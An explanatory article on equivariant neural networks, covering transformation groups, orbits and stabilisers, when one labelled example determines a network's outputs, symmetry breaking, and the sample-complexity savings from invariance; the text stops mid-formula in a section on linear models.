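# Can a neural network that is equivariant to a learned transformation group generalise from one example?

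## What are transformation groups, orbits and equivariance?

A neural network is equivariant to a set of transformations when transforming its input changes its output in a corresponding, known way. If someone shifts a photograph three pixels to the right, a network that outlines the objects in it should shift its outlines three pixels to the right. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change. For example, a network that labels the object in the photograph should give the same label wherever the object is. Ravanbakhsh (2020), in *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons*, traces the study of invariance in neural networks back to *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert's book on the limits of early networks. Much of the appeal of equivariance today is that it reduces the data needed for training, because a network that treats a tilted 7 like an upright one does not need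 separate labelled examples of tilted 7s.

### Groups and actions

A transformation group is a set of transformations that includes the identity (doing nothing), an inverse for each member, and the result of carrying out any one member after another. For example, the turns of a clock hand in steps of 30° form a group with twelve members, from 0° to 330°. A turn of 150° followed by one of 240° comes to 390°, which leaves the hand in the same place as a turn of 30°, and a turn of 330° undoes a turn of 30°. The set of all turns between −30° and 30° is not a group, because two turns of 20° make a turn of 40°, which is outside that range. A training set of slightly tilted pictures covers only a limited range of this kind.

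Groups can be infinite, like the group of all rotations about a point, and the order of composition can matter. Rotating a picture a quarter turn about a fixed point and then shifting it to the right puts it in a different place than doing the shift first.

A group action is a rule for how each element of a group moves each input. The identity e must leave every input unchanged, so ex = x, and moving x by h and then by g must give the same result as moving it once by the composite gh, so g(hx) = (gh)x. One group can act on many kinds of object. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* gives the example of a brain scan, where the same rotation can act on the scan's three-dimensional grid of values and on the 3 × 3 matrix that records the scan's pose, with quite different arithmetic in each case.

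Applying two transformations in turn must give the same result as applying their composition once, and a plausible rule can fail this requirement. Conrad's *Group Actions* gives an example in which a shuffle σ acts on a list by filling place i of the new list with the entry from place σ(i) of the old one. Under this rule, swapping places 2 and 3 of (5, 7, 9) and then places 1 and 2 gives (9, 5, 7), but composing the two swaps first and applying the rule once gives (7, 9, 5). Using the inverse of σ in the rule fixes the mismatch. The rule for turning a picture also uses an inverse. If g is the turn, the brightness of the turned picture at a point u is the brightness of the original at g⁻¹u, the point that g moves to u. A transformation that a network has learned from data has no such correction built in, and it may fail to compose.

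The two conditions imply that each transformation g sends different inputs to different outputs, because g⁻¹ reverses it: if y = gx, then x = g⁻¹y. Shifts and rotations of digital pictures satisfy this only approximately, because a shift pushes pixels off the edge and a 30° rotation blends neighbouring pixels. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) avoid the edge problem in their mathematics by treating a picture as a function on an infinite grid that is zero outside the frame.

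### Orbits

The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can produce from it. If the group rotates images in 30° steps, the orbit of a handwritten 7 consists of twelve pictures. Every input belongs to exactly one orbit, because two orbits that share an input are the same. If z is in the orbits of both x and y, then z = gx and z = hy for some g and h in the group. It follows that y = h⁻¹gx, so y is in the orbit of x and the two orbits are the same. When the group consists of all rotations of the plane about a point, the orbits are the circles centred on that point, plus the point itself.

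An action is transitive when it has a single orbit, meaning that for any two inputs, some element of the group turns one into the other. The twelve turns act transitively on the twelve positions of the clock hand. Bekkers, in *Group Equivariant Deep Learning*, contrasts shifts, which can move any point of the plane to any other, with rotations about a fixed point, which cannot change a point's distance from the centre. These rotations are therefore not transitive on the plane, but they are transitive on each circle around the centre. Every action is transitive on each of its orbits.

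Whether a group acts transitively depends on the space it acts on. Shifts act transitively on the positions in a picture but not on pictures themselves, because shifting a picture of a cat cannot produce a picture of a dog. Much of the literature on equivariant networks assumes transitivity on positions, which lets a network apply one small pattern detector at every position in the picture. The question of learning from one example concerns transitivity on the inputs themselves, which is a far stronger condition.

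The stabiliser of an input is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. A plus sign looks the same after turns of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so its stabiliser in the clock group has four elements, and its orbit has three pictures instead of twelve. For any finite group, the size of the orbit times the size of the stabiliser equals the size of the group, here 3 × 4 = 12. Stabilisers can also be infinite. Cohen, Geiger and Weiler (2018) point out in *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* that all rotations of a sphere around the axis through its north pole leave the pole where it is.

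An action is free if only the identity leaves any input unchanged. The clock group acts freely on the positions of the hand, since every turn other than 0° moves the hand. It does not act freely on a set of pictures that includes the plus sign. If an action is both transitive and free, exactly one transformation takes any given input to any other.

In the quotient space, each orbit is a single point. For rotations of the plane about a centre, this space is a half-line, with one point for each distance from the centre. For digits under rotation, it is a space of shapes where digits that differ only by a rotation share a point. A representative example is one labelled input that stands for its whole orbit, and so for one point of the quotient space.

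### Invariance and equivariance

Write f for the function from inputs to outputs. It is equivariant when

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x)

for every input x and every g in the group. On the left, g acts on the input. On the right, ρ(g) is the way the same transformation acts on the output, which may be an object of another kind. If f reads the time from a photograph of the one-handed clock, and g turns the hand by 30°, then ρ(g) adds an hour. If ρ(g) does nothing whatever g is, the equation becomes f(gx) = f(x), and f is invariant. Chemistry needs both. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy as it was, whereas the forces on its atoms rotate with it, as Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, explain.

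Even a network that only has to name objects usually needs more than invariance in its inner layers. Cohen and Welling object that if each layer discards the pose of the parts it detects, later layers cannot determine whether those parts are in the right arrangement. The network then cannot distinguish a face from a jumble of eyes and mouths. The usual design keeps the layers equivariant and makes only the last step invariant, for instance by averaging over all positions.

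A chain of equivariant layers is itself equivariant, provided that each layer's output transforms in the way the next layer expects. A single layer that is not equivariant can break the equivariance of the whole chain. Lippmann and Hamprecht illustrate this with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. A half turn takes the arrow (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which ReLU sends to (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves the arrow at (1, 1), and the half turn then takes it to (−1, −1). The two orders give different results, so ReLU applied to an arrow's coordinates is not equivariant to rotation.

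### Three ways to respect a transformation

The most direct way to make a network equivariant is to build the symmetry into its architecture, and convolution is the familiar example. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new picture, called a feature map, that marks where the filter's pattern occurs. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing, shifting the picture shifts the feature map, apart from effects at the edges.

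Convolution is not equivariant to rotation. A filter that responds to vertical edges will miss them once a quarter turn has made them horizontal. Cohen and Welling addressed this with group convolution, which applies one filter in every pose that the group allows. For shifts and quarter turns, the layer makes four turned copies of the filter and slides each across the picture, producing four feature maps from one set of weights. When the picture makes a quarter turn, each map turns with it and the four maps change places in a cycle. The output at the group element g is the sum, over all positions u, of x(u)ψ(g⁻¹u), where x is the picture and ψ the filter. Cohen and colleagues later proved that, under mild conditions on the group, every equivariant linear map between feature spaces of this type is a convolution of this general form, so using it excludes no linear equivariant layer. The drawback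 is size, since the number of feature maps grows with the number of poses. In three dimensions, the choice of finite rotation groups is also limited. Apart from sets of rotations that map one plane to itself, the only finite sets that close under composition are those of the Platonic solids.

A designer can also make a network equivariant without changing the network itself. Canonicalisation moves each input to a standard pose before the network processes it. Orbit averaging runs the network on transformed copies of the input and averages the outputs after aligning them. Canonicalisation can be exact if every input has a well-defined standard pose, and orbit averaging can be exact if the average covers the whole group.

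Augmentation, by contrast, changes the training data and leaves the architecture unconstrained. The network trains on transformed copies of the examples, each with the appropriate label. This works with any network and any transformation that can be computed. The resulting equivariance is usually only approximate, and Lippmann and Hamprecht stress that it may fail on inputs unlike the training data. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that even a network that respects the symmetry perfectly on its training set may break it on new data. In special settings, augmentation can produce exact equivariance. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, derive conditions under which it does so in networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single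 set. They also describe the choice between building symmetry in and learning it from augmented data as a continuing debate.

Practice has moved somewhat towards augmentation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had equivariance in its architecture, and AlphaFold 3 replaced it with training on transformed copies. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, a network of the type behind language models, to classify clouds of points in space using a limited number of transformed copies. On five classes of synthetic shape, a few copies per example were enough for shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For groups that distort angles, such as all invertible linear maps, the network needed many more copies and still did worse. On ModelNet10, a set of everyday objects in ten categories, shifts and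 rotations together were harder to learn than either alone. The network also kept much of its invariance under shifts and rescalings larger than those used in training, so a network trained on copies may fail on unfamiliar inputs but does not always do so. All of these tests used categories the network had trained on.

Architecture and augmentation both require a person to specify the transformations in advance. This is often impossible. For example, no simple formula describes what a change of expression does to the pixels of a face. In such cases a network can learn the transformation as an operator, for example from pairs of pictures taken before and after the change. Many methods learn a latent operator, a map on the network's internal representation that imitates the transformation of the input. Others stay closer to augmentation. *LieAugmenter* (2025), for instance, discovers symmetries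 by making the augmentations themselves learnable. A learned operator need not obey the rules of a group. Applying a learned 30° rotation twelve times should return a digit to its starting position, but small errors can add up, so this has to be tested.

### What one label can settle

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learning method needs to reach a given error. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) writes it as a function of the method, the range of problems the method has to handle and the error one will accept. Saying that a network needs a hundred examples therefore means little without stating the range of problems and the acceptable error.

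Equivariance lowers this number by letting one labelled example determine the correct outputs for its whole orbit. If the correct output for x is y, and both the task and the network obey the equation above, then the correct output for gx is ρ(g)y, so gx doesn't need its own label. The size of the reduction depends on the group. TacticAI, a system for analysing corner kicks in football, had only 9,693 training examples, according to the chapter *Group Convolution on Homogeneous Spaces*. Reflecting the pitch lengthwise, crosswise or both ways turns a kick from one corner into a kick from each of the others, so one labelled kick can stand for four. This still leaves thousands of orbits, and the symmetry is only approximate because many players who take corners have a preferred foot.

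At the other extreme, one label per class would be enough if we knew every symmetry of the task. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* considers the transformation that swaps two inputs with the same label and leaves all other inputs unchanged. This preserves every label, so it counts as a symmetry. Someone who knew all these swaps could get from one labelled cat to every other cat. But to write them down, they would already have to know which inputs are cats, which is what the network has to learn.

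Useful cases lie between the corner kicks and the swaps. In these cases, someone knows the transformations, or a network can learn them, without already having the labels. Whether one labelled example can stand for many then depends on how much of the task a single orbit covers, whether each transformation in the group has a consistent effect on the labels, and whether a transformation learned on some objects also holds for an object seen only once.

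## Why can one example be enough?

One example is most useful when all of an equivariant network's inputs lie on a single orbit of the group, which means that the group contains a transformation from any input to any other. The network's output for one input then determines its output for all the others.

### One value fixes the whole function

Suppose that a group G acts transitively on a set X of inputs, and that f is an equivariant function on X. Pick any input x₀. For any other input x, some transformation g in the group takes x₀ to x, because the action is transitive. Equivariance then gives

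f(x) = f(gx₀) = ρ(g)f(x₀).

The right-hand side contains only the value of f at x₀ and the known effect of g on outputs. Two equivariant functions that agree at x₀ therefore agree on all of X. So if the network and the function that gives the correct answers are both equivariant, and the network is right about x₀, it is right about every input in X. The argument does not depend on the number of inputs in X, the size of the network or the training method.

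Nobody has to check the equation separately for every transformation, either. If it holds for g and for h at every input, it also holds for their composition, because f(ghx) = ρ(g)f(hx) = ρ(g)ρ(h)f(x). Checking the 30° turn is therefore enough for all twelve turns of the clock hand. Wang (2026) uses this in *Certified World Models* to cover large sets of transformations with few checks. In one test, six checks covered all 64 combinations of six basic transformations.

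### A part with a marked edge

Suppose, for example, that a robot has to grip a square metal plate by the edge marked with a red stripe, using a camera that looks down on the plate. The plate always lies in the same place but can be at any angle, so X is the set of views of the plate at every angle, and G is the group of all rotations about the plate's centre. The network outputs an arrow from the centre towards the edge to grip. When the plate turns, the correct arrow turns by the same angle, so ρ(g) rotates the arrow by that angle.

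Someone demonstrates the grip once, with the stripe on the right, so the correct arrow is (1, 0). By the equation above, the arrow for a plate turned anticlockwise by an angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ), so the robot needs no second demonstration. At 130°, for example, the arrow is about (−0.64, 0.77), which points up and to the left, where the stripe now is.

The stripe makes the action free as well as transitive, so exactly one rotation takes the demonstrated view to any new one. The choice of where to grip the plate comes from the demonstration, and equivariance only extends it to other angles. If the demonstration had shown the robot gripping the corner 45° anticlockwise from the middle of the striped edge, the network would have found that same corner at every angle.

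Robotics researchers rely on the same effect. Transporter Net, a system for picking up and placing objects, learned good behaviour from very few demonstrations. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Transporter Network*, give its rotational equivariance as a key reason, because it let the system apply what it had learned directly to objects at new angles. They extended the equivariance to the angle at which the robot puts the object down, and the new version needed less data and succeeded more often. *Symmetries Here and There, Combined Everywhere* (2026) describes a two-armed humanoid robot that grasped a pan by its handle, with either arm, at five orientations it had not seen in training. The handle has the same role as the stripe. In that work the symmetry came from transformed copies of the demonstrations, so the proof above applies only to the extent that training made the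 robot's behaviour equivariant.

### Which outputs are possible

Without the stripe, the plate looks the same after a quarter turn. The network receives the same picture before and after the turn, so it must give the same output. But equivariance requires the output to turn with the plate. Both can be true only if the quarter turn leaves the output unchanged.

In general, let H be the stabiliser of x₀. For every h in H we have hx₀ = x₀, and so

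f(x₀) = f(hx₀) = ρ(h)f(x₀).

The output at x₀ must therefore have every symmetry that x₀ has. *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (Smidt, Geiger and Miller, 2020) identifies this with Curie's principle in physics, which says that any asymmetry in an effect must be present in its causes.

This condition is also sufficient. If every h in H leaves an output y₀ unchanged, we can define f(gx₀) = ρ(g)y₀. This is well defined if any two transformations g and g′ that take x₀ to the same input also give the same output. If gx₀ = g′x₀, then h = g⁻¹g′ leaves x₀ unchanged, so h is in H and g′ = gh. Therefore ρ(g′)y₀ = ρ(g)ρ(h)y₀ = ρ(g)y₀. The function is equivariant because f(k(gx₀)) = ρ(kg)y₀ = ρ(k)f(gx₀) for every k in the group.

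This gives the exact form of the single-example theorem. When the action is transitive, the equivariant functions on X correspond one to one to the outputs that the stabiliser of x₀ leaves fixed. Knibbeler (2024), in *Computing equivariant matrices on homogeneous spaces for geometric deep learning*, proves it for continuous groups such as rotations, with outputs on which the group acts linearly, and turns it into a recipe with four steps:

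1. Choose a base input x₀.
2. Find its stabiliser H.
3. For each input x, find a transformation that takes x₀ to x.
4. Find all outputs that H leaves fixed.

Moving each of the fixed outputs along with the transformations from the third step produces every equivariant function.

Suppose the inputs are points on a sphere, the outputs are arrows in three-dimensional space, and x₀ is the north pole. The stabiliser of x₀ consists of the rotations about the vertical axis, and the only arrows that all of these leave fixed are vertical. Rotating a vertical arrow to the other points gives arrows at right angles to the surface, all of the same length and all pointing outwards or all inwards. The only unknown is therefore the arrow's signed length, which one example supplies. No equivariant function fits an example with a sideways arrow at the pole. Knibbeler analyses the sphere for a family of output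 types and finds one free coefficient in each case. There are two for the hyperbolic plane, a curved surface with its own transitive group, when the outputs are 2 × 2 matrices.

The same reasoning works for finite groups. Bronstein (2024), in *Groups & Homogeneous Spaces*, gives the example of all permutations of n items, where the stabiliser of one item consists of the permutations of the other n − 1. Suppose an input marks one of five interchangeable players, and the output is a score for each player. The outputs fixed by the stabiliser give the marked player some score a and the other four the same score b. One labelled example supplies both numbers, whichever player it marks. If the label gives two unmarked players different scores, no equivariant function can reproduce it.

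### The plain square

A quarter turn leaves a square plate without a stripe unchanged, so an equivariant function must assign it an arrow that the turn also leaves unchanged. Turning the arrow (a, b) anticlockwise gives (−b, a). If these are equal, then a = −b and b = a, so both are zero. The zero arrow has no direction, so a deterministic equivariant network cannot choose a side.

If the demonstration gives the arrow (1, 0) and the network can return only (0, 0), the squared error stays at 1 however long the network trains. The zero arrow is also the average of the four arrows that point to the sides. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, describe a similar case with the energy curve U(x) = (x² − 1)², which has its two lowest points at x = 1 and x = −1. Reflection swaps the two, so a network equivariant to reflection cannot return either one. It returns their average,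 0, where the curve has a peak between them.

In an experiment of this kind, Smidt and colleagues trained one rotation-equivariant network to move the four corners of a rectangle to the corners of a square, which it learned quickly and accurately. They trained another to turn the square into the rectangle, and it failed however long they trained it. The rectangle could be long in either of two directions, and nothing in the square favours one over the other. The network's output for each corner was a pattern over directions instead of a single arrow, and it had two equal peaks, one for each possibility.

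The problem also occurs in walking robots. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) considers a humanoid that stands in a perfectly symmetric posture, under a controller that is equivariant to swapping left and right. The controller can lift the left foot only if it also lifts the right, so the robot cannot take a first step. It could jump with both legs, but it would land in another symmetric posture and still be stuck, unless an outside disturbance pushed it to one side. Nearby postures are also affected, because neural networks compute continuous functions. For the same reason, the plate's arrow must shrink towards zero as the stripe fades, even though a faint stripe still marks one edge.

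The remedy depends on whether the sides are really interchangeable. If only one side is correct, the input lacks information that the task needs, and someone has to add it, for example with the stripe. In *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024), the robot's state includes a phase variable that changes under reflection even when the posture does not, so a symmetric posture no longer makes the whole input symmetric. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) discusses giving the network a reference pose as an additional input. The network keeps the generalisation benefits of equivariance if it is equivariant to the input and the pose together. Smidt and colleagues used training to find the missing information. They gave the second network an extra input that started at zero and let training adjust it. The adjusted input distinguished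 the square's two directions while keeping all the rectangle's symmetries, which allowed the network to fit the rectangle.

If any side will do, the problem is asking for a single arrow. A quarter turn leaves the set of all four arrows unchanged, and it also leaves unchanged a distribution that gives each arrow a probability of one quarter. *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* therefore replaces equivariant functions with equivariant probability distributions over outputs. Xie and Smidt keep an equivariant function but give it a second input. They draw this input at random from a set in which every symmetry of the original input, except the identity, moves every member. For the square, it could be an arrow in a random direction, and the network could choose the side nearest to it. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*,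 loosen the definition of equivariance to allow for the input's own symmetry. Xie and Smidt object that this still gives no way to sample all the valid outputs.

One demonstration can be enough in this case too. If the robot may grip any side and the demonstration shows it gripping the right-hand one, applying the four turns in the stabiliser to that grip gives all four valid grips. Rotating these four grips together then gives the valid grips for a plain square at any angle.

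### Equal error along the orbit

So far the network has reproduced its one example perfectly. If it does not, equivariance determines how its error varies from input to input. Let t(x) be the correct output for x, and suppose that t is equivariant, like f. Suppose also that the loss ℓ, the measure of error, is invariant, meaning that it does not change when the same transformation acts on both the output and the correct answer. Then

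ℓ(f(gx), t(gx)) = ℓ(ρ(g)f(x), ρ(g)t(x)) = ℓ(f(x), t(x)).

The error is the same at every point of the orbit. If the network's arrow is 20° away from the stripe in one view of the plate, it is 20° away in every view.

This holds only if the loss is invariant. The squared distance between two arrows stays the same when both are rotated, but a loss that counts only the horizontal part of their difference can change. With such a loss, the same 20° mistake gives an error of about 0.06 when the stripe is on the right and about 0.34 when it is at the top.

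A network's error can be the same across an orbit and still be large. Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017), in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, point out that a function that always outputs 1, whatever its input, is equivariant to every permutation group. A wrong label also spreads along the orbit just as a right one does. If the demonstrator grips the edge opposite the stripe by mistake, the robot will grip the wrong edge at every angle.

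Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, measured this on networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Wang trained the networks on scenes in a limited range of orientations, then tested them on rotated copies of held-out scenes. The score was the squared prediction error divided by the squared size of the actual change, so always predicting no change scores 1. On 3D point clouds, the equivariant network scored about 0.43 in the orientations it had trained on and the same in all the others. That is better than predicting no change but far from accurate. Wang tried five sizes of internal representation, which improved the score by at most 18%.

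Wang trained a larger network without equivariance on the same data, with no rotated copies. It fitted the training orientations at least as well as the equivariant network did, but its error in the worst of the new orientations was about 17 times as large as in the old ones. The comparison is harsh, since adding rotated copies to the training data closed most of the gap. Wang also warns against reading much into the equivariant network's constant error, because the proof guarantees it, so measuring it mainly tests whether the code is equivariant. The more informative results were that the equivariant network was still equivariant after training, to about one part in a million, and that the non-equivariant one failed.

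The guarantee covers a whole system only if every part of it respects the symmetry. Wang gives the example of a planner that uses an equivariant network to choose a robot's movements. If the limits on those movements form a square, which looks the same only after quarter turns, the robot no longer performs exactly the same at every angle.

Wang proves the converse of the equal-error result in *Certified World Models* for free actions that preserve distances. If a network's error is constant along orbits for every equivariant target function, the network must be equivariant. For a free action, any output could be the correct one at x, including the network's own output f(x). If f(x) is correct, the error at x is zero, so the error at gx must also be zero. The correct output at gx is ρ(g)f(x), so f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x). The condition has to cover every equivariant target because a network that is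 not equivariant may have equal errors on one task by luck.

### The premises

The claim that one example is enough rests on four premises, and each of them can fail:

- Every test input lies on the orbit of the labelled example. If some inputs lie on other orbits, the example usually leaves their outputs open, since Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, prove that two equivariant functions can agree on all the training data and still differ on an orbit that the data miss.
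- The correct outputs have the symmetry, which, as *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) notes, equivariant methods explicitly assume. If they do not, an equivariant network must be wrong on some inputs, however much data it trains on.
- The network's transformations act on inputs and outputs as the true ones do. If the network turns its arrow clockwise whenever the plate turns anticlockwise, it can be right about the demonstrated view and point to the edge opposite the stripe after a quarter turn.
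- The label is right. If it is wrong, the network repeats the mistake on every input in the orbit.

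## How many examples are saved when there are many orbits?

Most tasks have more than one orbit, and equivariance alone does not let an example on one orbit determine the outputs on another. Patel and Soltanalian prove this by taking an input x₀ on an orbit with no examples and choosing two different outputs that the stabiliser of x₀ leaves fixed. Extending each output along the orbit gives two equivariant functions that differ on that orbit and agree on every other. The exception is an orbit whose stabiliser allows only one output, like that of the plain square plate, where equivariance determines the answer without any example.

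### What an unseen orbit costs

Suppose that there are M orbits, all equally likely, and that a fair coin has decided whether the label of each orbit is 0 or 1. After N random examples, the chance that a given orbit is still missing is (1 − 1/M)^N. On a missing orbit every prediction is wrong half the time. The expected error on a new input is therefore at least

½(1 − 1/M)^N.

Patel and Soltanalian derive this bound, and a learner that remembers the labels it has seen and guesses the rest attains it exactly.

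Suppose there are ten shapes, each of which can appear in 36 poses. A learner that accounts for the rotations has ten orbits to cover, and after 20 examples its bound is about 0.06. A learner that treats every pose of every shape as a separate case has 360 cases to cover, and after 20 examples its bound is about 0.47, hardly better than guessing. It needs about 758 examples to reach 0.06, which is 38 times as many. This ratio approaches 36, the number of poses, as the number of shapes grows.

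Rare orbits are harder to cover. An orbit that makes up 1% of the inputs is still missing from 100 random examples with probability 0.37.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Choosing examples at random wastes labels on orbits the learner has already seen. Seeing all ten shapes takes about 29 random examples on average, whereas picking one input from each orbit would take only ten. *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning* (Ayres, Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, GRINCO, for doing this when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. GRINCO measures distances between orbits instead of inputs, and repeatedly selects an input to label whose orbit is farthest from all the orbits chosen so far. To compare orbits, it turns each input into a description that is the same for every member of an orbit and different for different orbits.

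In the simplest test, the inputs were 800 points on four rays from the origin, and the label depended only on the ray. The group consists of all changes of scale, so each ray is an orbit, and dividing a point by its distance from the origin gives the description. With four labelled points, choosing at random gave 79% accuracy. Choosing points that were far apart in the plane gave 94%. This method can miss a ray, because two points on the same ray can be far apart. GRINCO picked one point from each ray and reached 100%.

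The gain on photographs was much smaller. Ayres and colleagues took 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made several copies of each by quarter turns, giving about 18,000 pictures in all. With 2,000 labels, GRINCO covered 1,997 of the 2,000 orbits and random choice covered 1,302, but GRINCO's accuracy was only one percentage point higher (78.4% against 77.4%). The coin-toss bound is far too pessimistic here because a cat in a new photograph looks like the cats in other photographs, so a network can often label it without an example from its own orbit.

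Choosing one input per orbit also matters less when the data contain few transformed copies. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, a standard method that labels the pictures where the classifier's top two classes score closest reached 80.5% accuracy, while GRINCO reached 78.2%. On the rotated set, that method dropped to 76.1% because fewer than a third of its labels went to new orbits, while GRINCO reached 79.7%. Part of this difference comes from GRINCO's classifier, which averaged its features over the four rotations, unlike the other method's.

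### When similar orbits have similar answers

If similar shapes tend to have similar answers, each example also carries information about the orbits around its own, and the number of examples needed depends on the size of the quotient space. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, work this out for kernel ridge regression. This method predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with a penalty on functions that vary too sharply. The function that measures similarity is called a kernel, and an invariant kernel gives the same value for every member of an orbit. With such a kernel, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most a constant times

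(σ² vol(X/G) / n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of labelled examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels.
- X/G is the quotient space, and vol(X/G) is its volume, which means length for a curve and area for a surface.
- d is the dimension of the quotient space, or how many coordinates it takes to say which orbit an input is on.
- s is the smoothness of the true function, roughly the number of derivatives it has.

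The theorem assumes that X is a smooth, closed and bounded space, such as a sphere, on which a compact group acts smoothly. It also assumes that s is greater than d/2 and that the true function is exactly invariant; the bounds are different when the assumed symmetry is wrong. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. This limit therefore applies to neural networks too, but the theorem guarantees the rate only for kernel methods.

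A finite group divides the volume by |G|, the number of its elements, and leaves the dimension unchanged. In the formula, this is equivalent to multiplying n by |G|, so each labelled example counts as |G| examples. The error falls by a smaller factor, |G| raised to the formula's exponent. For a function on a sphere with s = 2, the exponent is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. If the function is invariant under turns of 30° around the vertical axis, the effective number of examples rises 12-fold, and the error falls by a factor of 12^(2/3), or about 5.2.

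A continuous group lowers the dimension. Suppose the function on the sphere is invariant under all rotations around the vertical axis. Each orbit is then a circle identified by its latitude alone, so d falls from 2 to 1, and the exponent rises from 2/3 to 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 32,000 times as much data for an ordinary learner, and about 5,600 times as much for one that uses the symmetry. The advantage therefore grows with the accuracy required, whereas a finite group saves at most a fixed factor.

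A smooth function on a sphere is a sum of wave patterns of increasing frequency, just as a sound is a sum of pure tones. There are (L + 1)² independent patterns up to frequency L, and only L + 1 of them stay the same under every rotation around the axis. A learner that needs the patterns up to frequency 9 therefore has to estimate 100 numbers without the symmetry and 10 with it. Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove a general version of this count for any compact group, and the rate follows from it.

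Many common kinds of data have both types of symmetry. A cloud of m interchangeable points in space has 3m coordinates. Shifts and rotations remove six of them, and ignoring the order of the points multiplies the effective number of examples by m!. For ten points, m! is about 3.6 million, but the quotient space still has 24 dimensions. For a very smooth function with s = 20, removing the six coordinates raises the exponent only from 0.57 to 0.63.

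### One orbit with noisy labels

The theorem requires d to be positive, so it does not cover a transitive action, where the quotient space is a single point. That case is simple enough to work out directly. An invariant function on one orbit is a constant c, and each label is c plus noise of variance σ². The average of n independent labels has an expected squared error of

σ²/n.

Without noise, one example gives c exactly, in agreement with the single-example theorem. With noise, further examples help only by averaging out the noise, and which poses they show doesn't matter.

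The same method works for equivariant outputs such as the arrow for the striped plate. If gᵢ turns the reference view x₀ into the i-th training view, then ρ(gᵢ)⁻¹ turns the i-th label back to match x₀, and the learner can average the aligned labels. With twenty-five demonstrations at arbitrary angles, the arrow's typical error is a fifth of what it is with one.

### How soon the full saving arrives

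A finite group of |G| elements can reduce the number of examples needed by less than a factor of |G| when the data set is small. Tahmasebi and Jegelka discuss functions on a circle that are symmetric under a left–right reflection, a group of two elements. Up to frequency K there are 2K + 1 wave patterns on the circle, of which K + 1 are unchanged by the reflection. That is two out of three at K = 1 and 11 out of 21 at K = 10, and the share approaches one half only as K grows. A learner with few examples can estimate only the lowest frequencies, where the symmetry removes less than half of the patterns it would otherwise have to estimate.

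Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, turn this into a correction for finite samples, also for kernel regression. Their inputs are lists of m numbers, scaled to lie on a sphere, and their groups rearrange the entries. With n examples, the invariant kernel performs as if it had n/ν examples, where ν is the largest share of invariant patterns at any frequency above a certain cut-off. As n grows, the cut-off rises and ν falls towards 1/|G|.

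The gain arrives sooner when the rearrangements change a list more. A cyclic shift moves every entry, so for long lists the gain from the m cyclic shifts arrives quickly. The group of all m! rearrangements also contains swaps of just two entries. A swap barely changes a long list, so a smooth function would give nearly the same output anyway, and knowing that the outputs are equal adds little. For lists of 24 entries, the full gain is 24!, about 6 × 10²³, but the error term in the bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the frequency. The same analysis guarantees a smaller gain of about three billion that arrives much sooner.

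Bietti and colleagues saw the delay in tests on synthetic lists of 12 entries. One transformation group shifted the entries cyclically within six blocks of two, which gives 2⁶ = 64 elements. Another shifted them within two blocks of six, which gives 6² = 36. The improvement from the 64-element group came later, although its eventual gain is larger.

If all we know about the true function is that its slope is bounded, the error for lists of 12 entries falls as n^(−2/13), with or without a finite group. Even the full gain, which multiplies the effective sample size by 64, therefore reduces the error by a factor of only 1.9.

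These results keep the length of the list, m, fixed while the number of examples grows. *Learning with Invariances in Random Features and Kernel Models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) analyses the case where both grow together. According to Bietti and colleagues' summary, an ordinary kernel needs about m^ℓ examples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ, and an invariant one needs about m^(ℓ−α), where α depends on the group. For cyclic shifts α is 1, so the saving is a factor of m, the size of the group. For a quadratic function of 100 entries, the number of examples needed falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. For groups whose size grows exponentially with m, however, the saving in this analysis may be only a power of m. The theory therefore predicts enormous savings for very large groups only when there are many examples compared with the number of entries.

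Some of the saving remains when the transformations do not form a group. Bietti and colleagues also consider functions that change little under small distortions, such as shifts of a few pixels. Their bound again improves with the number of allowed distortions, though by less than for exact invariance.

### Linear models

For a linear model the saving can be calculated exactly, even with little data. Suppose that ten identical thermometers measure the same temperature, each with its own random error, and that a learner has to estimate the temperature from the ten readings. The best linear estimate gives all ten the same weight, because swapping two thermometers changes nothing. A learner that does not know this has ten weights to fit. Patel and Soltanalian prove that, for normally distributed data, least squares with m inputs has an expected excess error of

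mv/(n − m − 1),

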